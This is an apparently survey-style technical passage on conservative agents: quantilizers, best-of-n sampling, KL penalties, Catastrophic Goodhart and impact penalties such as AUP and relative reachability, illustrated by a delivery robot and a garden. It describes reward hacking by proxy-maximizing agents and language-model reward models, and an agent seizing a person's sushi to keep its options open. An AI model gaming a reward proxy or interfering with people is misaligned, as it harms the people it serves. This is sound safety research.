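If every candidate reward function overrates flattery, pessimism can't protect an agent from it, but a designer can still limit how hard the agent pursues a high score. This limit is the purest form of plain conservatism, because the agent has a single reward function and doesn't expect to learn anything. Its caution comes from staying close to behaviour that people already trust.

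### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks its action in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it.
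2. It ranks the actions by proxy reward.
3. It goes down the ranking until the actions make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and discards the rest. If one action straddles the cut-off, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
4. It picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities.

At *q* = 1 the agent samples its actions from the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it settles on the highest-scoring action that has any probability under that distribution.

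The actions that survive the third step originally had a total probability of *q*, so the fourth step multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q*. Write *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*. Then *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over the actions gives

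$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most a hundred times, even if the cost function is unknown.

The quantilizer also gets the most expected proxy reward of any rule that keeps expected cost within 1/*q* times the base's for every possible cost function. Such a rule cannot take any action *a* with probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, because it would break the limit if that action carried the whole cost. The quantilizer maximizes proxy reward under these caps by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

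### The shortcut at one trip in a hundred

Suppose that human drivers take the shortcut across the patch on 1% of trips and the detour on the rest. The robot's proxy ignores plants, so it scores the shortcut at 10 and the detour at 3. With *q* = 0.1, the robot samples from the top tenth of the base distribution, which contains all the shortcut trips (1% of the total) and enough detours to make up the other 9%. It therefore crosses the patch on 10% of its trips. If the owner values the plants, each crossing is worth 53 less to her than the detour, and if she doesn't, it is worth 7 more.

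| Driver | Trips across the patch | Expected loss if she values the plants | Expected gain if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 10% | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Proxy maximizer | 100% | 53 | 7 |

The bound on the loss is 0.53/0.1 = 5.3, and the quantilizer reaches it exactly. (A question to the owner was also worth 5.3, but in that calculation 0.1 was the probability of harm.) The calculation of the bound doesn't use *p*, the probability that the owner values the plants, so the quantilizer would cross equally often whether *p* were 0.001 or 0.9.

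At *p* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected score is 3.1, compared with 4 for always taking the shortcut and 8.3 for asking. A risk-neutral robot that trusted its own *p* would have no reason to quantilize, because its expected score is linear in how often it crosses, so it would do best by either always crossing or never crossing. The reason to quantilize is distrust of *p*, which a Bayesian agent with a trustworthy prior would not need.

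### What the designer has to trust instead

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out the assumptions. He splits the true reward into an explicit part *U*, which the agent receives, and an implicit part *I*, which it doesn't. He then assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −*k* under the base distribution, so that people demonstrate whatever they forget to specify. If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true expected reward is at least

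$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

For an owner who values her plants, the implicit reward of the shortcut is −60, the true reward of −50 minus the proxy's 10. The drivers cross on 1% of trips, so *k* is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is 3.7, so the guarantee is 3.7 − 6 = −2.3, which equals the quantilizer's score with this owner.

A quantilizer therefore depends on a good base distribution instead of a good prior. If the drivers crossed the patch on 10% of trips, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would cross it every time. The bound would still hold, but it would be 53, which is the full loss.

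The ban on positive implicit rewards also matters. If drivers stop to water the plants on half their trips (a hidden +50) and drive over them on the other half (a hidden −50), the implicit reward averages zero, so *k* is zero and the base looks safe. But trips without watering are quicker, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 selects only the trips that destroy the plants and loses 50 every time. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

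Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses do, either pure imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a blog post on the same problem, describes the favourable case as a trade-off in which each value of *q* gives the highest explicit reward for a given guarantee on the implicit reward.

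Long tasks weaken the bound. Suppose the plants survive one or two crossings but die if a vehicle crosses on three deliveries in a row. Human drivers do this in one in a million runs of three deliveries. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that decides each delivery separately does it in one in a thousand runs, which is (1/*q*)<sup>3</sup> times as often. Over *T* separate steps, the factor can reach (1/*q*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

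A quantilizer that ranks whole plans for the three deliveries does much better, crossing three times in a row in only one run in 100,000. Both robots average 0.3 crossings per run, so they collect the same proxy reward. However, ranking whole plans takes much more computation as the plans get longer. Deciding step by step is safe if the harms from separate steps add up, since the total then stays within 1/*q* times the base's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an independence assumption of this kind and gives an efficient algorithm for tasks with many steps. This example violates the assumption because the harm to the plants depends on the combination of steps.

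Quantilizing also gives the robot no reason to ask the owner. Since the proxy reward doesn't depend on the answer, asking can only lower the score. Asking and then taking the shortcut scores 9, compared with 10 for taking it without asking. The robot may still ask sometimes if the drivers it imitates do, but it would be copying them rather than seeking information.

A quantilizer also cannot single out the irreversible action. If the drivers also used a quick, harmless gate on 1% of trips, and it had the same proxy reward as the shortcut, the robot would use the gate as often as it crossed the patch. The base distribution shows only that both actions are rare, whereas a penalty on lost options could tell them apart.

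Rarity can still be a useful warning sign. A common worry about agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its base distribution.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewards it for being further right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

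Agents that maximized the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned higher true rewards. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, but larger values of *q* made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Imitating people was therefore enough to prevent the exploitation, and selecting the highest-scoring recordings usually added nothing.

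Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for the guarantee, because the bumper trick can lower the true reward but nothing hidden can raise it. Carey therefore expected quantilization to work best there, but it worked best in Hopper. One possible reason is that Hopper had more data. The agents learned from recordings of the base behaviour, and the top 1% was about four of the 380 recordings for Video Pinball and about 38 of the 3,835 for Hopper. Leaning forward also tended to accompany good performance among the human players of Hopper, so ranking by the proxy picked out better examples.

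### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers of language models use a method closely related to quantilization, called best-of-*n* sampling. The model draws *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If a single draw produces answer *a* with probability *D*(*a*), best-of-*n* returns *a* with probability at most *n* times *D*(*a*). The expected harm that the reward model misses is therefore at most *n* times that of a single draw, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

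If the robot draws ten routes from the human drivers' distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy reward, it crosses the patch 9.6% of the time. It crosses 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500. More computation makes the rule less conservative, even though the model and the reward function stay the same.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true reward can change direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't rule out steady improvement.

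A simple example shows how stronger optimization can first raise and then lower true value. Suppose an answer's true value equals the fraction of answers it beats on the proxy score, except that the top 1% are worthless exploits. A randomly chosen answer is worth 0.49 on average. Best-of-10 raises this to 0.81, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.36 because a sample of 100 usually contains an exploit. A quantilizer averages 0.85 at *q* = 0.1 and 0 at *q* = 0.01.

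Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm searches for the amount of optimization at which the true reward peaks. It requires a set of answers scored on both the true and the proxy reward, so someone must already be able to measure the true reward.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The paper criticizes methods that favour typical answers as too conservative, because they can reject better answers that are only slightly unusual. Its own method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers the score of answers that look unfamiliar. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew. This is still plain conservatism, but it targets answers on which the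 reward model is likely to be wrong rather than all rare answers.

### More candidates for a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-*n* on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, proposes up to 75 short movement sequences. A verifier simulates each one and scores it half on safety and half on progress with the task. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, such as random noise in the positions of objects or an arm that responds too strongly to commands. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

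| Candidates | Verifier | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 | With errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 | Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Extra candidates helped on average even when the verifier made mistakes, but the mistakes eliminated about four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations. In some tasks, extra candidates did harm. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, going from 30 to 75 candidates cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Each of these figures comes from only 50 runs, and the researchers chose the example because it showed reward hacking.

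Their analysis of individual decisions is stronger evidence about the mechanism. They took a rule that rejects every candidate the verifier expects to be unsafe and applied it to the same saved situations with different numbers of candidates. The number of unsafe choices the verifier missed rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. This increase is far smaller than the fifteenfold growth in the best-of-*n* bound, but a safety filter can't remove these errors because it relies on the same faulty predictions.

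The researchers also tried soft best-of-*n*, which picks at random but gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. With noisy object positions, the improvement was smaller, and no setting was best for every error. Changing the weights on safety and progress helped in the tasks near human hands but made both measures worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

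### The KL penalty

RLHF limits optimization during training. Its objective rewards a high proxy score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a base policy, usually the model before this stage of training. Write *π* for the trained policy and *π*<sub>0</sub> for the base. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

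The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the trained policy favours actions the base policy rarely takes. The designer sets *β*, the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(*U*(*a*)/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

With the human drivers as the base and *β* at about 2.92, the robot with the KL penalty crosses the patch on 10% of trips, like the quantilizer. If an error in the proxy raises the shortcut's score from 10 to 100, the quantilizer still crosses on 10% of trips because it uses only the ranking, but the robot with the KL penalty crosses on practically every trip. The penalty limits the average change in log probability, not the change for any single action, so a large enough error can outweigh it.

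Sampling directly from the best policy under a KL penalty is impractical for a language model, so Khalaf and colleagues approximate it with a version of best-of-*n* that picks the number of samples at random. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the base model exceeds the minimum possible for the same average reward by at most 0.007.

### Heavy-tailed errors

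How badly the penalty can fail depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

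Suppose that, under the base policy, an output's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. If a new policy produces them once in ten thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 100 or more. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0017, so even at *β* = 1,000 the penalty is about 1.7.

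If the true utility has no such extremes, the new policy is no more useful than the base, because it behaves the same way 99.99% of the time. If the rare outputs are also dangerous, the new policy is worse than the base, because it makes them a hundred million times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as likely.

The quantilizer's cap prevents that disaster, but it doesn't make the proxy informative. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true utility falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, because almost every very high score comes from an error. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility keeps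 rising.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, which is light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would rate extremely highly. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so the search found no way to get a high reward while keeping the KL penalty small.

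These tests suggest the catastrophe is unlikely for those two models. Even where it is possible, training may not lead to it, because the bad policies are only one family among many that score well. A bounded reward function also prevents it. But the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of the true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

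### A reward set hidden in the penalty

A KL penalty appears to have nothing to do with uncertainty about objectives, since the agent has one reward function. Yet maximizing reward minus the penalty is mathematically the same as planning for the worst case over a set of reward functions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an opponent who subtracts an amount *Δ*(*a*) from the reward of each action. For a single decision, the result is

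$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U - \Delta] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The proof takes one line. For any *Δ* that satisfies the constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \beta \log \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \;\le\; 0.$$

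The middle step holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The opponent can therefore take away at most the penalty, and it takes away exactly that much by choosing *Δ*(*a*) = *β* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*)).

For the robot with *β* ≈ 2.92 and the original proxy, the opponent lowers the shortcut's value by 6.72 and raises the detour's by 0.28. Both are then worth 3.28, so the robot cannot gain by crossing more or less often. This resembles the Lavaland robot's pessimistic planning, except that nobody specified the set of rewards.

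Two earlier papers proved related results. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studied a common training method that rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. In one experiment, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. A robot trained in the standard way almost always hit the barrier, but one trained to be unpredictable had learned many routes and often got past it. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) showed that the equivalence holds for a very broad class of penalties.

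So this kind of conservatism does contain a hidden reward set, but the set may leave out the harm that matters. At *β* ≈ 2.92, no reward function in the set values the shortcut below about −3.4, and those near that limit give the detour an enormous value. An owner who values the shortcut at −50 and the detour at 3 is not in the set. Carey shows that a quantilizer also solves a worst-case problem. Its reward set contains every hidden cost whose average under the base distribution is at most *k*, which includes this owner when *k* = 0.6. Two rules that send the robot across the patch equally often can therefore protect against quite different objectives.

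Rewarding unpredictability is equivalent to a KL penalty with a base policy that gives every action the same probability. With that base policy and the same *β*, the robot crosses the patch on 92% of trips instead of 10%. The policy is still robust to a set of reward functions, but it is not cautious about the plants. The earlier policy's caution came from the human drivers' habits, which were built into its base policy.

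Those habits may well reflect what people care about, since drivers who know that an owner loves her garden tend to avoid it. An agent could treat their behaviour as evidence and update its probability of harm. The KL penalty makes no such update and treats every departure from the base the same way, whether the drivers avoid the patch out of respect for the plants or because it is muddy.

The opponent's rewards also don't describe anything a person might want. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The opponent chooses these rewards because they offset the agent's preference for the goal, and nobody designing the task would consider them a plausible view of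 its purpose.

The breadth of Husain and colleagues' result is another reason not to infer from the penalty that the agent holds a belief. The result covers any concave objective, including pure imitation of an expert, where the agent has no reward function to be uncertain about. If a worst-case interpretation were enough to show uncertainty about objectives, an agent that merely copied an expert would count as uncertain too.

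A belief about what the owner wants should also stay the same when the robot changes its plans. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, the reward set depends on the policy, so the opponent can choose which rewards to reduce based on where the agent tends to go. In the KL version, the set depends only on the base policy and *β*, so it doesn't change if the owner tells the robot that she has no use for the plants. A posterior over rewards would shift towards those that favour the shortcut.

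## Impact penalties and uncertainty about future objectives

An impact penalty depends on what an action does to the world, whereas a KL penalty depends on how rarely the base policy takes the action, regardless of its effects. The best-studied impact penalties measure how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve, so a robot with such a penalty has a reason to spare the plants even if human drivers cross the patch every day.

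An agent that is unsure of its objective but expects to learn it also has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it may later need the options they destroy. Some researchers therefore see an impact penalty as a way to approximate how such an agent would behave. If they are right, uncertainty and conservatism are partly the same explanation of caution.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

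Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two parts. The first is a reference state *s*′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The second is a measure *d* of how far the current state *s* departs from *s*′. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′), where *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

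A simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to *s*′. But this measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more with no further penalty. It also fails when the task itself is irreversible, because an agent that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg.

Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let *N*(*x*; *y*) be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state *x* to state *y*, and let *γ* be a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant states count for less. The reachability of *y* from *x* is the highest average of *γ*<sup>*N*(*x*; *y*)</sup> that any plan achieves, or zero if the agent can never get there. Writing this as *R*(*x*; *y*), the penalty is the average loss over all the states in the set *S*:

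$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the garden has two patches, each alive or destroyed. That makes 40 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both patches are alive. If it destroys one patch, it can reach only 20, so with *γ* = 1 the penalty is 0.5. If it destroys both, it can reach only 10, and the penalty rises to 0.75. The simple measure gives 1 in both cases.

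Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Neither push is strictly reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Agents with the simple measure took the quickest route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

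### Random goals that protect unlisted things

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*N*</sub> as well as its task reward *R*. Write *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) for the most reward the agent could collect under *R*<sub>*i*</sub> after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

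$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. (Later versions drop it and average the changes instead.)

The auxiliary rewards can be random. In the gridworld experiments, each one assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, and nobody told the agent what counted as a side effect. Five such rewards were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals: breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves the vase, and those are likely to include the unknown correct one.

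Suppose an environment has one patch of plants and ten places to stand, which makes 20 states, half of them with living plants. A patient agent pursuing a random reward would settle in the state with the highest reward. There is a 50% chance that this state has living plants, in which case destroying the patch lowers what the agent can achieve. With five independent random rewards, the chance that destroying the patch lowers what the agent can achieve on at least one of them is 31/32, or about 97%, even though none was designed with plants in mind.

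This protection covers only what the robot's description of the world includes. If that description leaves out the plants, no reward function defined on it can depend on them.

The designer also has to choose *λ*. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing under any auxiliary reward. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so finishing the task is worth 1 − *λ*. An agent with *λ* above 1 therefore never finishes, while smaller values allow side effects again.

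Turner and colleagues loosely describe *λ* as the designer's belief about how far the reward function might be wrong. The agent itself assigns no probabilities to objectives and does not plan for a correction, so AUP is plain conservatism by the definitions used here. Its inventors nevertheless justify it by imagining a designer who corrects the reward function later.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have dozens of states, while SafeLife, a benchmark based on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Its cells live or die according to their neighbours, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, noted that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

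Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. They then compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They measured side effects as damage to green cells, and the task reward ignored this damage.

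| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried a cruder penalty for any cell that differed from its initial state. In the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, it prevented side effects well, but the agent earned less reward. In the remaining task, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing whatever it did. AUP also failed when *λ* was large enough, because the agent stopped moving altogether.

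These results support the sceptics on the first of the four claimed benefits. An agent with one arbitrary auxiliary reward and no prospect of learning the true objective caused much less damage, and on some tasks it lost no reward. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested agents in the environments where they had trained, and an agent may still do damage while learning.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents and adjusted its strength during use. They report that this reduced harmful behaviour in coding tasks and text games.

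### What to do until the truth arrives

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli start instead with an agent that is uncertain about its objective. They use a simplified assistance game in which the human reveals the full true reward function at some random time *t*. The agent can't learn anything about it before then, and can't affect when the human reveals it. They give the example of a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible customers.

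Before time *t*, the agent's behaviour can't depend on the true reward, so the averaging argument applies and only the mean reward $\bar R$ counts. After time *t*, the agent pursues the true reward as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Write $V^*_R(s)$ for the most it can achieve under reward function *R* from state *s*. Apart from a scaling factor, the value of a plan *π* for the waiting period is

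$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\bar R(s_i)\big] \;+\; \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_t)\big]\Big]\right].$$

The first term is the mean reward the agent collects while it waits. The second term, which captures option value, is the agent's average ability to achieve the possible objectives once it knows which is right. This decomposition is the paper's Theorem 2.7. The value of a single mean objective can't replace the second term, because the agent will choose a different plan for each *R*.

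If every state has the same mean reward, the agent should only keep its options open. If it could achieve the same amount from every state, it should only maximize mean reward. If the objective is never revealed, the second term disappears and the best the agent can do is maximize mean reward, as in the robot's original choice of the shortcut.

The result becomes simpler when the truth has the same chance *h* of arriving at each step. A designer who knows only the average waiting time can use one divided by that time. Theorem 2.9 then shows that the best plan for the waiting period maximizes an ordinary reward function,

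$$R'(s) = (1-h)\,\bar R(s) + h\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big],$$

with the discount factor reduced to (1 − *h*)*γ*. A designer could give *R*′ to an agent with no uncertainty about its objective, and until the truth arrived, it could follow the same plan. This is more than a curiosity, because planning with a hidden objective is very hard to compute in general and planning with an ordinary reward function is much easier.

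Proposition 3.3 rewrites *R*′ so that it looks like an impact penalty. If *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>∅</sup> is the state that some default policy would have reached by step *i*, the agent can equally well maximize

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{h}{1-h}\; \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V^*_R(s_i)\Big].$$

This is the mean reward minus a weight times the average loss of attainable value, where the weight is the odds that the agent learns the true objective at the next step. In the theorem, the weight follows from how soon people will correct the agent, whereas the designer of an AUP agent has to find *λ* by trial and error.

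### Waiting for the truth about the plants

Suppose the owner is away and the robot can't contact her. Each day of waiting reduces the robot's reward by 1, and each day there is a probability *h* that she returns and tells the robot whether she values the plants. The average wait is 1/*h* days. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, the robot expects 9.3, the same as when it could ask her, so the expected value of waiting is 9.3 − 1/*h*. This is more than the 4 it expects from the shortcut when *h* is above 1/5.3, or about 0.19.

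| Daily chance of learning the truth | Average wait | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 8.3 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 7.3 | Wait |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 5.3 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 10 days | −0.7 | Take the shortcut now |

The robot's belief about the plants and its rule of maximizing expected reward are the same in every row. Changing only its prospect of learning is enough to make it wait instead of destroying the patch.

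An impact penalty can reproduce this behaviour. If the owner values the plants, crossing reduces the best outcome still available from +3 to −50. Averaged over her two possible objectives, the loss is 0.1 × 53 = 5.3. Let the designer subtract *h* × 5.3 from the value of crossing, which leaves 4 − 5.3*h*. Waiting a day and then crossing without an answer is worth 3. The penalized robot therefore waits when 4 − 5.3*h* is below 3, which is again when *h* is above 0.19. (The detour doesn't win either, because it also gives up an option, the 7 that the robot would gain by crossing if the plants don't matter.)

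The match depends on a designer who knows *h* and measures the loss over the owner's possible objectives. A designer whose proxy ignores plants has less information. The proxy scores the shortcut at 10 and the detour at 3, so a fixed penalty for destroying the patch must exceed 7 to send the robot around it. If the owner then says she has no use for the plants, neither the scores nor the penalty changes, so the robot still takes the detour and gives up 7 for no benefit. The uncertain robot takes the shortcut as soon as she tells it this.

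The fixed penalty does better when an answer is unlikely. At *h* = 0.1, the uncertain robot crosses the patch at once and accepts a one-in-ten chance of destroying something she values, while the robot with the fixed penalty goes around it.

### Scoring a penalty by later corrections

The researchers compared AUP with an agent that simply maximized the original reward, judging both by the standard of their delayed-revelation game. They used two of the earlier gridworlds. In Options, the agent can wedge a crate into a corner on its way to a goal. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. They stopped each agent after ten steps, gave it an objective it had never seen, and added up what it had earned under that objective and what it could still earn.

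| World | Random objectives on which AUP did better | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

In Options, the penalty helped with most objectives. In Damage, it made almost no difference to the typical objective, but its gains were larger than its losses, so the mean effect was slightly positive. The researchers could not explain why the results differed between these worlds.

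Another objective rewarded reaching the goal and penalized the side effect. Under it, AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. Under the reverse objective, which rewarded the side effect and penalized the goal, AUP lost by only 2 and 20. An agent that has not yet wedged the crate can still do so if people turn out to want it.

The experiment supports the idea that a penalty can serve an uncertain agent's purposes, but AUP itself had no such purposes, and the researchers did not include an agent that solved the delayed-revelation game directly. They say they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to that game. One difference is that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas the theorem lets a gain under one objective offset a loss under another. The difference didn't matter in these two worlds, since a version of the penalty without the absolute value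 led to the same behaviour.

### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) had already derived a penalty from a related idea. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their agent receives an extra reward for its ability to complete an unknown next task. Each possible task *i* is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the agent would need *N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) steps to complete task *i* from state *s*, the extra reward is proportional to the average of *γ*<sup>*N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)</sup> over the tasks.

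According to the 2022 paper, this is approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with a prior under which every state is equally likely to be the one people want. However, the weights are chosen differently. Krakovna and colleagues set theirs as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its current task.

An agent that values its future options for their own sake has a reason to interfere with what people do. In one test world, a person at the end of a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt is about to eat a dish. Once the person eats it, no later task can involve that dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. In the garden, a robot like this might stop the owner from digging up her own plants.

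To prevent such interference, Krakovna and colleagues add a default policy, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary agent that follows it from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it, so the exponent becomes the larger of the two step counts. If the dish would have been eaten under the default policy, the imaginary agent never completes the tasks that need it, so the real agent gains nothing by rescuing it. In a world without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

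The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode. In the coin game, the agent collects two coins and may push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Took the sushi | Broke the vase | Wedged the box | Side effects in the coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
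| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The sushi result also counts against the uncertain agent. The delayed-revelation theorems don't rule out its taking the dish, and it would have much the same reason to do so if its prior treated all states alike. The designer could address this with a better prior, which gives weight to the person's wish to eat, or with a default policy, which works without any knowledge of what the person wants.

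### Choosing what to compare with

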